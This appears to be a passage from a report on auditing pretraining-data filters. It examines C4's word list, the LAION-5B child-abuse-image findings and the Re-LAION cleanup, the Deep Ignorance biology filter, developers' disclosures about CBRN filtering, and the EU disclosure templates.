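Comparing the last two versions shows that the word list removed about 30 million documents (7.6%) containing 42 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If Google had reported only the share of documents removed, readers would have greatly underestimated how much text was missing. A hazard filter with a low threshold could similarly remove a disproportionate number of textbooks and long scientific papers.

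### What the word list removed

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, but others covered science, medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

The 31% does not measure the filter's precision, because Raffel and colleagues were targeting offensive language in general, so removing a page of hate speech would also be correct. The figure also classifies documents by cluster, and a cluster can contain a few documents on other subjects. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that even human annotators would not fully agree on which removals were right. Still, if the sample is representative, about 21 million of the 30 million removed documents came from clusters that were not largely sexual.

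The researchers then tested whether the list removed some groups' writing more than others'. They searched for 22 patterns that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each pattern and removal:

PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

PMI is zero if mentions and removals are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. It was highest for words about sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay". The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore what the rule targeted, but a substantial minority was about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

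The largest differences were between dialects. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model may be less accurate on web pages than on tweets, and the researchers measured the language of the documents, not the identity of their writers. But the model's errors would have to be very large to explain a nearly sevenfold difference.

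An auditor could easily have missed this difference. Only 0.07% of the documents in the finished corpus were in African American English, which implies that the list removed roughly 185,000 such documents. A random sample of 1,000 removed documents would include about six of them. The overall removal rate of 7.6% would not have revealed the difference either. To find it, an auditor has to decide in advance which groups to compare and calculate each one's removal rate.

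Raffel and colleagues described their rule accurately, but readers could not have worked out these effects from the description, because the effects depend on the corpus as well as the rule. Someone who read the word list might have guessed that it would catch some medical pages, but not that it would remove 42% of the documents in one dialect. Raffel and colleagues filtered out offensive language, placeholder text and source code because they considered them unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying. They did not claim that everything they removed was offensive.

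Dodge and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of offensive documents that the filter removed. They point out that text can be hateful without containing any listed word, so some hateful text probably stayed in the corpus.

### C4 after the check

Dodge and colleagues recommended that dataset creators stop using word lists to filter web text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) instead describes blocking 4.6 million web domains and scoring the words in each page's address, which avoids removing a medical article for one word in its text. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose developer still removed every document containing a listed word, although the list included ambiguous words such as "zak", which also means "bag". The developer acknowledged that the list was strict and planned to add other measures.

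Hugging Face used some of C4's quality filters to build FineWeb, a much newer corpus, so a description of C4's rules can be relevant to an audit of FineWeb.

### What LAION-5B's creators disclosed

LAION is a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets and models. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) introduced the organisation's largest dataset, which contains 5.85 billion pairs of image links and captions from Common Crawl. The images stay on the websites that host them. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on subsets of LAION-5B.

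The LAION-5B paper gives an auditor the method, thresholds and approximate counts for its selection of image-text pairs in a few sentences. The researchers used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a text, and removed English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This reduced 50 billion images to just under 6 billion.

The account of the filter for illegal content is much shorter. Schuhmann and colleagues write that they computed CLIP embeddings, numerical representations of images or text, "to filter out such samples". They do not give a threshold, the number of images removed or an error rate for this step. They warn that automated filters are "far from perfect" and that harmful images are likely to get through.

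The researchers kept offensive but legal images and tagged them so that users could decide what to exclude. Their software tagged 3% of images as "NSFW", meaning pornographic or sexualised. They advised against relying on the tags to create a safe dataset and recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research.

The supplement to *LAION-5B* contains a datasheet based on Gebru and colleagues' questions. Asked about preprocessing, the dataset's creators first say there was none, then add that "certain images were removed on the basis of safety". In the next answers, they say they did not save the raw data and link to their software. The datasheet has an answer to every relevant question, but it gives an auditor almost no information about the filter for illegal images.

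The supplement does report error rates for an NSFW classifier: it caught 96.45% of the NSFW images in a test set and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the others. However, these figures are for an early classifier, and the creators write that they later moved to a different one. The figures also cannot describe the tags in the finished dataset. If p is the share of images that are really NSFW, the classifier would flag this share of the dataset:

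flagged share = 0.9645 × p + 0.0796 × (1 − p)

Even if p were zero, the classifier would flag 7.96% of the images, but the paper reports 3%. An auditor would therefore be wrong to report 96.45% as the recall of LAION-5B's tags, and it would be a worse mistake to apply that figure to illegal images, which the test did not cover.

### The Stanford investigation

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the investigation.

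Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. The investigators mostly checked images from the dataset against these lists. Some were cryptographic hashes, such as SHA-256, which match only exact copies of a file. Others were perceptual hashes, which are designed to match even if someone has resized or slightly altered an image. The investigators also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find candidates not on any list.

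The investigators did not look at the images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) confirmed the matches where possible. This is strong evidence by auditing standards because the reference lists and the confirmation both came from organisations independent of LAION.

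MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives a count of at least 1,008 images, with thousands more suspected. LAION later said that the 1,008 included images classed only as "likely CSAM".

Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) presents the case as an extreme example of AI developers not having or sharing clear records of their training data. That is only partly fair to LAION, which had published a paper, a datasheet, its code and the dataset itself, but no measurement of how much illegal material its filter missed.

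### LAION's response

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) wrote that it had a zero-tolerance policy for illegal content and had developed "rigorous filters" to remove it before release. It referred readers to an announcement from August 2021 for details.

That announcement predates LAION-5B. According to the datasheet, the creators filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, and LAION has since written that it "refined" its filters before releasing its datasets. An auditor could not assume that a description from August 2021 matched the filter that ran months later on a much larger dataset.

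LAION also objected to how it learned of the findings. LAION (2024) says it heard about the report from Bloomberg the day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It argues investigators should tell a dataset's owner first so that the owner can act quickly. However, 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats that their datasets might contain CSAM.

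Withdrawing LAION-5B did not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the dataset where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, an AI company, later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

### Re-LAION-5B

On 30 August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. It had worked with C3P, Stanford and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. LAION compared hashes of the original images with its partners' lists and removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might lead to private information about children.

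LAION could do this without opening any suspect link because it had computed hashes of the images in early 2023 to stop attackers from replacing images in the dataset with false ones. A hash recorded for one purpose can therefore make a different check possible later, even if the developer has not saved the raw data.

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
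| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total after removing overlaps | | 2,236 |

The three match counts add up to 2,861, so the lists presumably overlapped. The table also shows how much the result depends on the reference list. With only the IWF's list, LAION would have found 18 matches, less than 1% of the eventual total, and might have concluded that its original filter had worked almost perfectly.

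LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to suspected CSAM known to its partners, and believes many no longer work. It says the number refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of them. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) had suggested there were probably thousands more, because the Stanford team had examined only part of the dataset.

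LAION's evidence does not fully settle this dispute. LAION used MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, which match only exact copies, so they would miss resized images. They would also miss any image that no organisation had listed, and Thiel found many new candidates that outside parties later verified. The figure is an upper bound on exact copies of listed images, but the number of illegal images could be higher.

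Nobody can calculate the original filter's recall from these figures either, because its creators did not report how many illegal images it had removed. LAION nevertheless concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that dataset creators also use hash lists from expert organisations.

Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, and researchers must give their affiliation to download either one. For the larger version, LAION also removed about 65 million pairs that its classifier and a keyword filter had flagged as suspicious. For the smaller version, it removed about 176 million, including most sexual content. Later research, such as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), uses the cleaned dataset.

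These extra removals had the useful side effect of making the suspected abuse images harder to identify. Anyone with an old copy can find the pairs to delete by comparing it with the new release. If LAION had removed only the 2,236 links, that comparison would have produced a list of suspected abuse images. Because LAION removed more, those links make up only about one in 29,000 of the removed pairs. The developer of a hazard filter could hide dangerous documents among harmless ones in the same way, but would lose the harmless data.

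The reported counts do not quite add up. LAION-5B had 5.85 billion pairs, and LAION gives the size of Re-LAION-5B as 5.53 billion, about 320 million fewer. Even the removals for the smaller version account for only 176 million of these. There may be a simple reason, such as links lost during processing, but an auditor would want a count for each step.

### What access made each check possible

The table compares what the creators disclosed about the word list in C4 and the illegal-content filter in LAION-5B before outsiders examined them.

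| Audit question | C4 | LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The word list, the one-word threshold and the unit of removal | The general technique, with links to software |
| Scope | One Common Crawl snapshot | Common Crawl, with dates for the filtering |
| Execution | The corpus's final size and scripts that others could run, but no count for the word list | The final size, but no count of illegal images removed |
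| Effect | No measurement | A warning that harmful images were likely to remain |
| Link | T5 named as a model trained on C4 | Several models named, some trained on subsets |

C4's creators specified their filter almost completely, while LAION-5B's only outlined theirs. Neither group measured its filter's effect, which outsiders later examined.

Dodge and colleagues needed the documents that the C4 filter had removed. Raffel and colleagues had not published them, but Common Crawl and the scripts were public, so Dodge and colleagues could recreate the set and find documents that the filter should have kept. Nobody could easily do the same for LAION-5B, because its creators had not saved the raw data, and images on the web change or disappear. That difficulty is a good reason for developers to keep what their filters remove.

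To find what the filter had missed, the Stanford investigators needed the retained set and the lists of known abuse images. Each investigation therefore covered only one side of its filter's effect.

Dodge and colleagues also noticed that T5's vocabulary, the set of word fragments it reads, came from the cleaned corpus and lacks the listed words, so T5 splits "sex" into "s" and "ex". This trace of the filter in the model shows only which data the developers used to build the vocabulary. They could have trained the model on other data.

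Outsiders could not have made either check on a private corpus. They would have had no retained documents to compare with a reference list. They could still have downloaded Common Crawl, but without the developer's rules and list of sources, they could not have worked out what the developer had removed. When they released LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues similarly argued that closed datasets make it very hard or even impossible to investigate models properly.

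Openness also had a downside in this case, because LAION had publicly distributed links to illegal images. PetaPixel quotes Thiel as arguing at the time that such a dataset should not have been open-sourced without much more rigorous attention. That objection is even stronger for a corpus that might contain weapons instructions.

A private developer could get some of the same benefits by letting a child-protection organisation or an auditor compare hashes inside the developer's systems. This would work less well for dangerous biology, because somebody would first have to compile a list of known hazardous documents, and an exact hash would no longer match if a website had changed a single word.

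## How hazard filters have been documented: Deep Ignorance and the developers' reports

The filters for C4 and LAION-5B targeted offensive language and illegal images. Developers have published much less about filters for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the fullest account. O'Brien and colleagues report most of the facts an auditor would want about the biology filter they built, so it is a good test of what the documentation formats can record.

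### Building the filter

The team started from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, and from scientific papers that the test's makers had sorted into 24,453 containing "proxy" knowledge and 66,360 on general biology. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted specialised terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then judged whether each was relevant to biological risk. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms.

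The team also excluded terms that were too common in general biology, but the paper describes this step in two ways. One sentence appears to define a ratio of proxy papers to general papers, with a cutoff of 0.4. The next states that proxy papers make up at least 40% of each term's occurrences. A term found in 40 proxy papers and 100 general ones has a ratio of 0.4, but proxy papers make up only 29% of its occurrences. An auditor would need the code to find out which rule the team applied.

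Documents that the blocklist flags can go to the classifier, which splits a long document into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Long documents therefore have more chances of removal, as they did with C4's word list. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the second training stage.

The next table compares three versions of the filter. The proxy score is a model's average on two harder versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing would give 25%. The general score is the model's average on four tests of unrelated abilities.

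| Filter | Removed, first stage | Removed, second stage | Proxy score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% | 33.7% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist alone, then blocklist and classifier with threshold 0.0105 | 8.42% | 4.96% | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.9% | 55.5% |

The strongest filter lowered the proxy score to near chance with little effect on general ability. The filtered models also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing biology, although they could still use that information when a prompt included it.

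The version with a threshold of 0.5 reduced the proxy score by about 61% as much as the strongest filter did, but removed a ninth as many documents in the first stage. The share of documents removed therefore poorly predicts a filter's effect, even when the filters share a blocklist and a training corpus.

The filters' names can also be confusing. In the main text, "Weak Filter" refers to the third filter in the table, which used the blocklist alone in the first stage. The Hugging Face collection from O'Brien and colleagues includes a model called `e2e-weak-filter`, whose data went through the classifier in both stages. An auditor who knew only that a model had "the weak filter" could check the wrong data.

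### What the filter removed

The first stage had 409,935,485 documents, so the blocklist removed about 34.5 million. For the second stage, the paper reports 89,061,637 documents in total, but its counts for the eight sources add up to 88,961,637. The difference of exactly 100,000 looks like a slip and is too small to affect the percentages.

Most of the documents removed from the second stage were scientific papers or web pages. The paper prints 12 examples, two from each of six sources. Several have nothing to do with dangerous biology: a page about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They also suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier, which they trained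 only on English.

### The recall figure

The team tested the blocklist on two labelled sets. The first consisted mainly of scientific papers and versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and the blocklist had 98.02% recall and 58.28% precision on it. The second also included web pages, and recall was 98.21% and precision 44.02%. A reader might therefore conclude that the blocklist catches 98% of proxy documents on the web too.

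However, the team had picked those web pages from documents that the blocklist had already flagged. Its recall on them was bound to be 100%. The counts for the paper's test data are consistent with this:

papers and rewrites: 98.02% of 9,782 ≈ 9,588 caught

web pages: 1,027 of 1,027 caught

combined recall: (9,588 + 1,027) / (9,782 + 1,027) ≈ 98.21%

The result matches the reported figure to two decimal places. The test shows only that the blocklist flags papers similar to those that supplied its terms. It therefore provides no evidence about proxy documents on the web that the blocklist misses, such as a page that explains the same biology in everyday words. The same selection lowered the precision, because the blocklist had also flagged every harmless web page in the set.

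The paper gives no recall or precision for the classifier. The team did not measure either filter on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been difficult. They instead inferred high recall from the models' low scores on WMDP-Bio, the proxy test. These scores are reasonable evidence for the topics the test covers, but a model could score badly even if hazardous documents on other topics remained in its data.

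An auditor would probably not have found this problem in a summary. A datasheet entry with "recall: 98.21%" would be accurate and specific but misleading unless it explained where the test documents came from.

### What the team released

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, including versions saved during training, and the unfiltered versions of both training datasets. The paper also links to the filtering code. The Hugging Face collection lists neither the blocklist nor the classifier, so an auditor would have to look for them in the code repository.

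The team withheld its "dataset of filtered pretraining data" as a precaution. This phrase could mean the removed documents or the retained ones, and the collection contains neither. The paper also redacts the criteria that Llama used to decide whether a term or document was hazardous. An outsider can therefore read how the filter works but not the full definition of what it was meant to remove.

With the blocklist, an auditor could rerun the simplest version of the filter on CPUs and compare the share of documents removed with the reported 8.42%. Rerunning the classifier would take more equipment. The team's full filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 GPUs, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is about 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours needed to train one model. The paper puts filtering at less than 1% of training's computing operations, but an auditor should use the GPU-hours to plan a rerun.

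The public model card is much less detailed than the paper. EleutherAI's card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists the data sources and the filter used for each model at each stage, but not the threshold or the share of documents removed. EleutherAI also posted one saved version of a filtered model without a card. People who found only that page would have to infer the filtering from the model's name.

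### The same filter in three formats

Suppose that the team wanted to document the version of the filter that used a threshold of 0.0105 in the second stage.

In a datasheet, almost all of this information would go in the answer about preprocessing, and the next two answers would link to the unfiltered data and the code.

A Data Card would divide the same information among several fields. The exclusion field would let the team describe each of the eight sources separately, which would help because the blocklist and the classifier disagreed much more about documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, than about scientific papers. Document counts before and after filtering would go in the comparative summary, and the lack of a recall figure would go under residual risks.

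In a Croissant file, the team could describe the filtering as a PROV-O activity:

```json
"prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "deep-ignorance-annealing-mix" },
"prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
  "@type": "prov:Activity",
  "prov:label": "Biology blocklist and classifier",
  "prov:used": [
    { "@id": "blocklist-6178-terms" },
    { "@id": "modernbert-classifier" }
  ],
  "audit:threshold": 0.0105,
  "audit:documentsIn": 89061637,
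  "audit:shareRemoved": 0.0496
}
```

As in the earlier example, the "audit" terms are invented, and so are the names of the blocklist and classifier files.

The table shows where each format would hold the facts. "Structured field" means the format has a separate entry for the value. "Free text" means the value would have to go into a prose answer, and "no place" means no question or field covers it. Facts that need an invented term in Croissant count as free text, because the format itself offers only prose for them.

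| Audit question | Fact | Deep Ignorance's answer | Datasheet | Data Card | Croissant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Rule in words | Blocklist, then classifier | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Specification | Version of the blocklist and classifier | 6,178 terms and a ModernBERT-Large model | Free text | Free text | Structured field |
| Specification | Threshold | 0.0105 | Free text | Free text | Free text |
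| Scope | Data covered | Eight named sources | Free text | Free text | Structured field |
| Scope | Training stage | Second of two | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Execution | Documents examined | About 89 million | Free text | Structured field | Free text |
| Execution | Documents removed | 4.96%, or about 4.4 million | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Execution | Documents retained | Not reported | Free text | Structured field | Structured field |
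| Effect | Measured misses | Not measured on this data | Free text | Free text | Free text |
| Link | Hash of the retained files | Not reported | No place | No place | Structured field |
| Link | Record of the training run that read the files | Model names only | No place | No place | No place |

The team replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text similar. An auditor therefore cannot calculate the number of documents removed by subtracting the total after filtering from the total before. A Data Card with only those two totals might show almost no change, although the filter had removed more than 4 million documents. Documentation of a filter should list additions separately.

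The threshold, the number of documents removed and the measured misses are the most useful details for telling a strong filter from a weak one, but they are free text in all three formats.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with weights anyone can download. OpenAI cannot withdraw downloaded copies, so safeguards before release matter more than they do for a model that stays on its servers. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers hazard filtering in one sentence, which states that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. These filters target information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

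OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss identifies the filter, which was reused from GPT-4o, and the training stage, so it is more informative than "we filtered our data". But an auditor cannot tell from it what the filter's rule was, what data sources it covered or how much it removed. The reused filter may also work less well on newer data. OpenAI gives June 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss's knowledge, and GPT-4o was already public in May 2024, so some of the data is probably newer than the filter. Testing the filter on a sample of the newer data would show whether it still works.

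*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a companion paper from OpenAI, repeats the statement and adds that the company downsampled several biology datasets "by a factor of approximately two". Downsampling means training the model on less of a dataset. Unlike hazard filtering, it reduces harmless and hazardous documents alike, and a model can still learn from those that remain. The paper does not name the datasets.

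O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements about filtering in 2025 documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that none gave precise details of what the developer had filtered, how, how much, or how it had evaluated the result. In a blog post about the project, they add that none precisely measured how filtering had changed a model's capabilities.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a much fuller account later that month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested several ways to detect CBRN content, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data.

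They chose a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, because their largest classifier was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. With a threshold of 0.939, the filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The post presents this as a 33% reduction, because it measures the change against the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The fall of 2.9 percentage points describes the same result. Performance on tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

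To test the classifiers, Chen and colleagues had a language model write harmful and harmless documents. The chosen classifier had an F1 score of 0.94 on these. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An auditor cannot work out a filter's recall from its F1 score alone. A score of 0.94 could mean that precision and recall are both 94%, but it could also mean perfect precision and 89% recall, in which case the filter would miss about one harmful document in nine.

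The experiment also showed that a good score on synthetic test documents may not carry over to real data. The classifier that scored best on them, with an F1 of 0.96, was a larger model following written instructions. When the researchers added it as a second check after the small classifier, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's score on harmful questions. They suggest that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones. This result is the strongest evidence here that an auditor should ask for results on samples of the actual corpus.

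Chen and colleagues did read samples of the real documents that their classifier flagged, and they report that these matched what they wanted to remove. They give no sample size or error rate, and the check could not reveal what the filter missed. The post also does not state how many documents the filter removed, and readers cannot work this out from the final counts, because the researchers drew on a larger pool to give both datasets the same number of examples.

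Most importantly for an audit, the post describes an experiment and does not name any released model that Anthropic trained on the filtered data. It is good evidence that the company had a working filter in August 2025, but it does not show that any particular version of Claude was trained on filtered data.

The table compares the answers that each developer's publications provide.

| Audit question | O'Brien and colleagues | OpenAI, on gpt-oss | Chen and colleagues |
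|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Method, threshold and code, with some criteria redacted | A reused CBRN filter | Type of classifier and threshold |
| Scope | Named sources in two stages | Pretraining data; some unnamed biology datasets downsampled | An unnamed pretraining dataset |
| Execution | Share of documents removed | No counts | No counts |
| Effect | Blocklist recall on papers; comparison of models | No measurement of the filter | F1 on synthetic documents; comparison of models |
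| Link | A filter listed for each released model, without hashes | The two gpt-oss models named | No released model named |

The statements from OpenAI and Anthropic all date from August 2025. An auditor should also read the current system card for the model being audited, which may give more detail or describe a different filter.

### Why developers publish so little

Most explanations of why companies withhold details of pretraining come from outsiders. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that they do so for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues give the same two reasons in their blog post. A full list of sources could show a competitor how to build a better corpus, or show a publisher that a company had used its books.

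Developers of hazard filters also have to avoid directing malicious readers to dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues explain that they could be relatively open because proxy knowledge is not dangerous in itself, but they still redacted their criteria and withheld data. A company that filters for actual weapons instructions would have more reason for secrecy, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to publish everything they published.

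These reasons justify withholding some facts much more than others. A company could report the share of documents removed without naming its sources or revealing the size of its corpus. It could also publish an estimate of recall, with the sample size and method, without identifying any hazardous documents. A low estimate might embarrass the company or encourage people to look for the knowledge that remained, but neither trade secrecy nor copyright explains why the estimate is missing.

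A filter's threshold is the easiest number to publish, but on its own it is one of the least informative. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 and Deep Ignorance's threshold of 0.0105 apply to scores from different classifiers, so comparing them does not show which filter is stricter.

The hash of a large retained file reveals almost nothing about its contents. But if a developer published a hash for every removed web page, anyone with the same pages could hash them and identify which were removed. These page hashes and other sensitive items could go to an auditor under restricted access, while the file hashes, the share removed and the recall estimate could be public.

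## What EU and California law require developers to disclose about filtering

O'Brien and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic described their hazard filtering voluntarily. The European Union has required developers to document their training data since August 2025, and California has done so since January 2026. Both laws cover filtering only in general terms, so a developer can probably comply with either without disclosing a hazard filter's threshold, counts or error rates.

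### The documents that the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires each developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform many different tasks, to prepare three documents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces this requirement.

| Document | Legal basis | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it |
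| Information for downstream developers | Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| Public summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | Everyone |

Annex XI of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", the number of data points, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and measures "to detect the unsuitability of data sources". Annex XII, as published on the European Commission's site, covers curation but not measures to detect unsuitable sources.

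Developers of models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from providing the first two documents unless the model poses a "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. They must still publish the summary, which may therefore be the only training-data record that EU law requires for some downloadable models.

### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a form that developers can use to compile the information for the first two documents. Four of the form's items concern filtering.

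| Item | What the developer enters | Level of detail | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| How data was obtained and selected | The methods used | 300 words recommended | AI Office, national authorities |
| Number of data points | The size of the training data and the unit of measurement | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation methodologies | A "general description" of the processing | 300 words recommended | AI Office, national authorities, downstream developers |
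| Measures to detect unsuitability of data sources | Any methods used to find unsuitable sources | 400 words recommended | AI Office, national authorities |

A hazard filter belongs under the data curation item because that item covers all the processing that turned the acquired data into training data. The recommended length leaves little room to describe the filter. If a corpus had FineWeb's eight processing steps and a hazard filter, the developer would have about 33 words for each of the nine steps. The form's example of filtering is the removal of irrelevant content such as advertisements.

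Published virology might also count as an unsuitable source. The item's examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and unlawfully processed personal data, but the list is "not limited to" these. But developers judge suitability by the model's intended uses, and one selling a model to biologists could reasonably consider virology journals suitable. The item also concerns whole sources, while a hazard filter usually removes individual documents from sources the developer wants to keep.

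The number of data points would rarely show what a filter did. In the billion-document example, the corpus shrank from 1 billion documents to 998 million, which both round to 1.0 × 10⁹. The strongest filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the first stage from about 410 million documents to 375 million. The AI Office could see that difference at two significant figures, but a national authority would get 4 × 10⁸ for both. However, the form covers only the data used for training, so neither would receive the count from before filtering.

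The form has an item for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of the model's files, but none for hashes of the training data. That evidence could help an auditor confirm which model the form describes, but not which version of the training data the developer used.

The Code's record-keeping rules are more useful. Signatories must check the documentation's quality and integrity, protect it from unintended changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release in the EU. An auditor with access could compare the versions to see when a filter's description changed.

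Independent auditors are not among the form's recipients, so they would have to request a copy from the developer. The AI Office could request a threshold, a removal count or a log that the form does not cover, because signatories must also give it "any additional information" it needs for its tasks. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and limit it to what is strictly necessary.

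### The public summary

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the public summary. The template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and has sections on general information, data sources and data processing. Its main aim is to help people, especially copyright holders, exercise their legal rights, which explains most of what it leaves out.

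Section 3.2 of the template covers the removal of illegal content. Developers give a "general description of measures taken", such as keyword lists and classifiers, but don't have to disclose trade secrets. The section's examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. A terrorist group's weapons manual might count as illegal content, but a virology paper in a scientific journal would not, because publishing it is lawful. The instructions also exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A developer could therefore complete this section correctly without mentioning its biology filter.

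A developer could voluntarily describe the filter in the next section, which is for other information about data processing. The filter could also appear in the list of large public datasets, where a developer that used only part of a dataset must give its "general approach to selecting those parts". That approach could reasonably include hazard filtering. However, the template does not treat a filtered copy of a public corpus as a new dataset, so a developer that trained on one would list the corpus under its usual name.

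The list can also omit the datasets that matter most for biology. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of the public data they used in that format after processing. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the cutoff is 300 billion tokens, so a collection of 50 billion tokens of biomedical papers might be covered only by a general description of the smaller datasets.

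Developers must list the top 10% of domain names, by amount of content taken, for data they collect from websites themselves. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. An auditor could look for scientific publishers in this list and then check whether the filter covered their pages.

The template has developers report the size of their training data only in broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest corpus in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The European Commission chose this level of detail deliberately, explaining that the template keeps developers' curation methods confidential. An auditor would therefore learn little about a filter even from a perfectly completed summary.

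### Five documents scored in early 2026

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) scored the few summaries they could find against 242 criteria, 17 of them on data processing. Their "transparency" score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and their "usefulness" score combines accessibility and ease of understanding.

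| Model | Developer | Data processing: transparency | Data processing: usefulness | Overall grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 100% | 100% | A, A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 100% | 100% | B+, A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 92% | 100% | B+, B+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 99% | 71% | B+, C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 52% | 0% | D, F |

Only the first four were labelled as public summaries. The researchers included Microsoft's document because its structure was similar. Microsoft responded to a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which does not answer the question.

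The researchers found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI as of January 2026. Enforcement had not begun, and these companies may have published some since.

The 100% scores measure how well developers completed the template. Its data processing section covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content, so a developer could score 100% without a hazard filter. The researchers scored the documents by reading them and did not compare them with the training data. One researcher scored each document and another verified the scores, which gives less assurance than two independent ratings.

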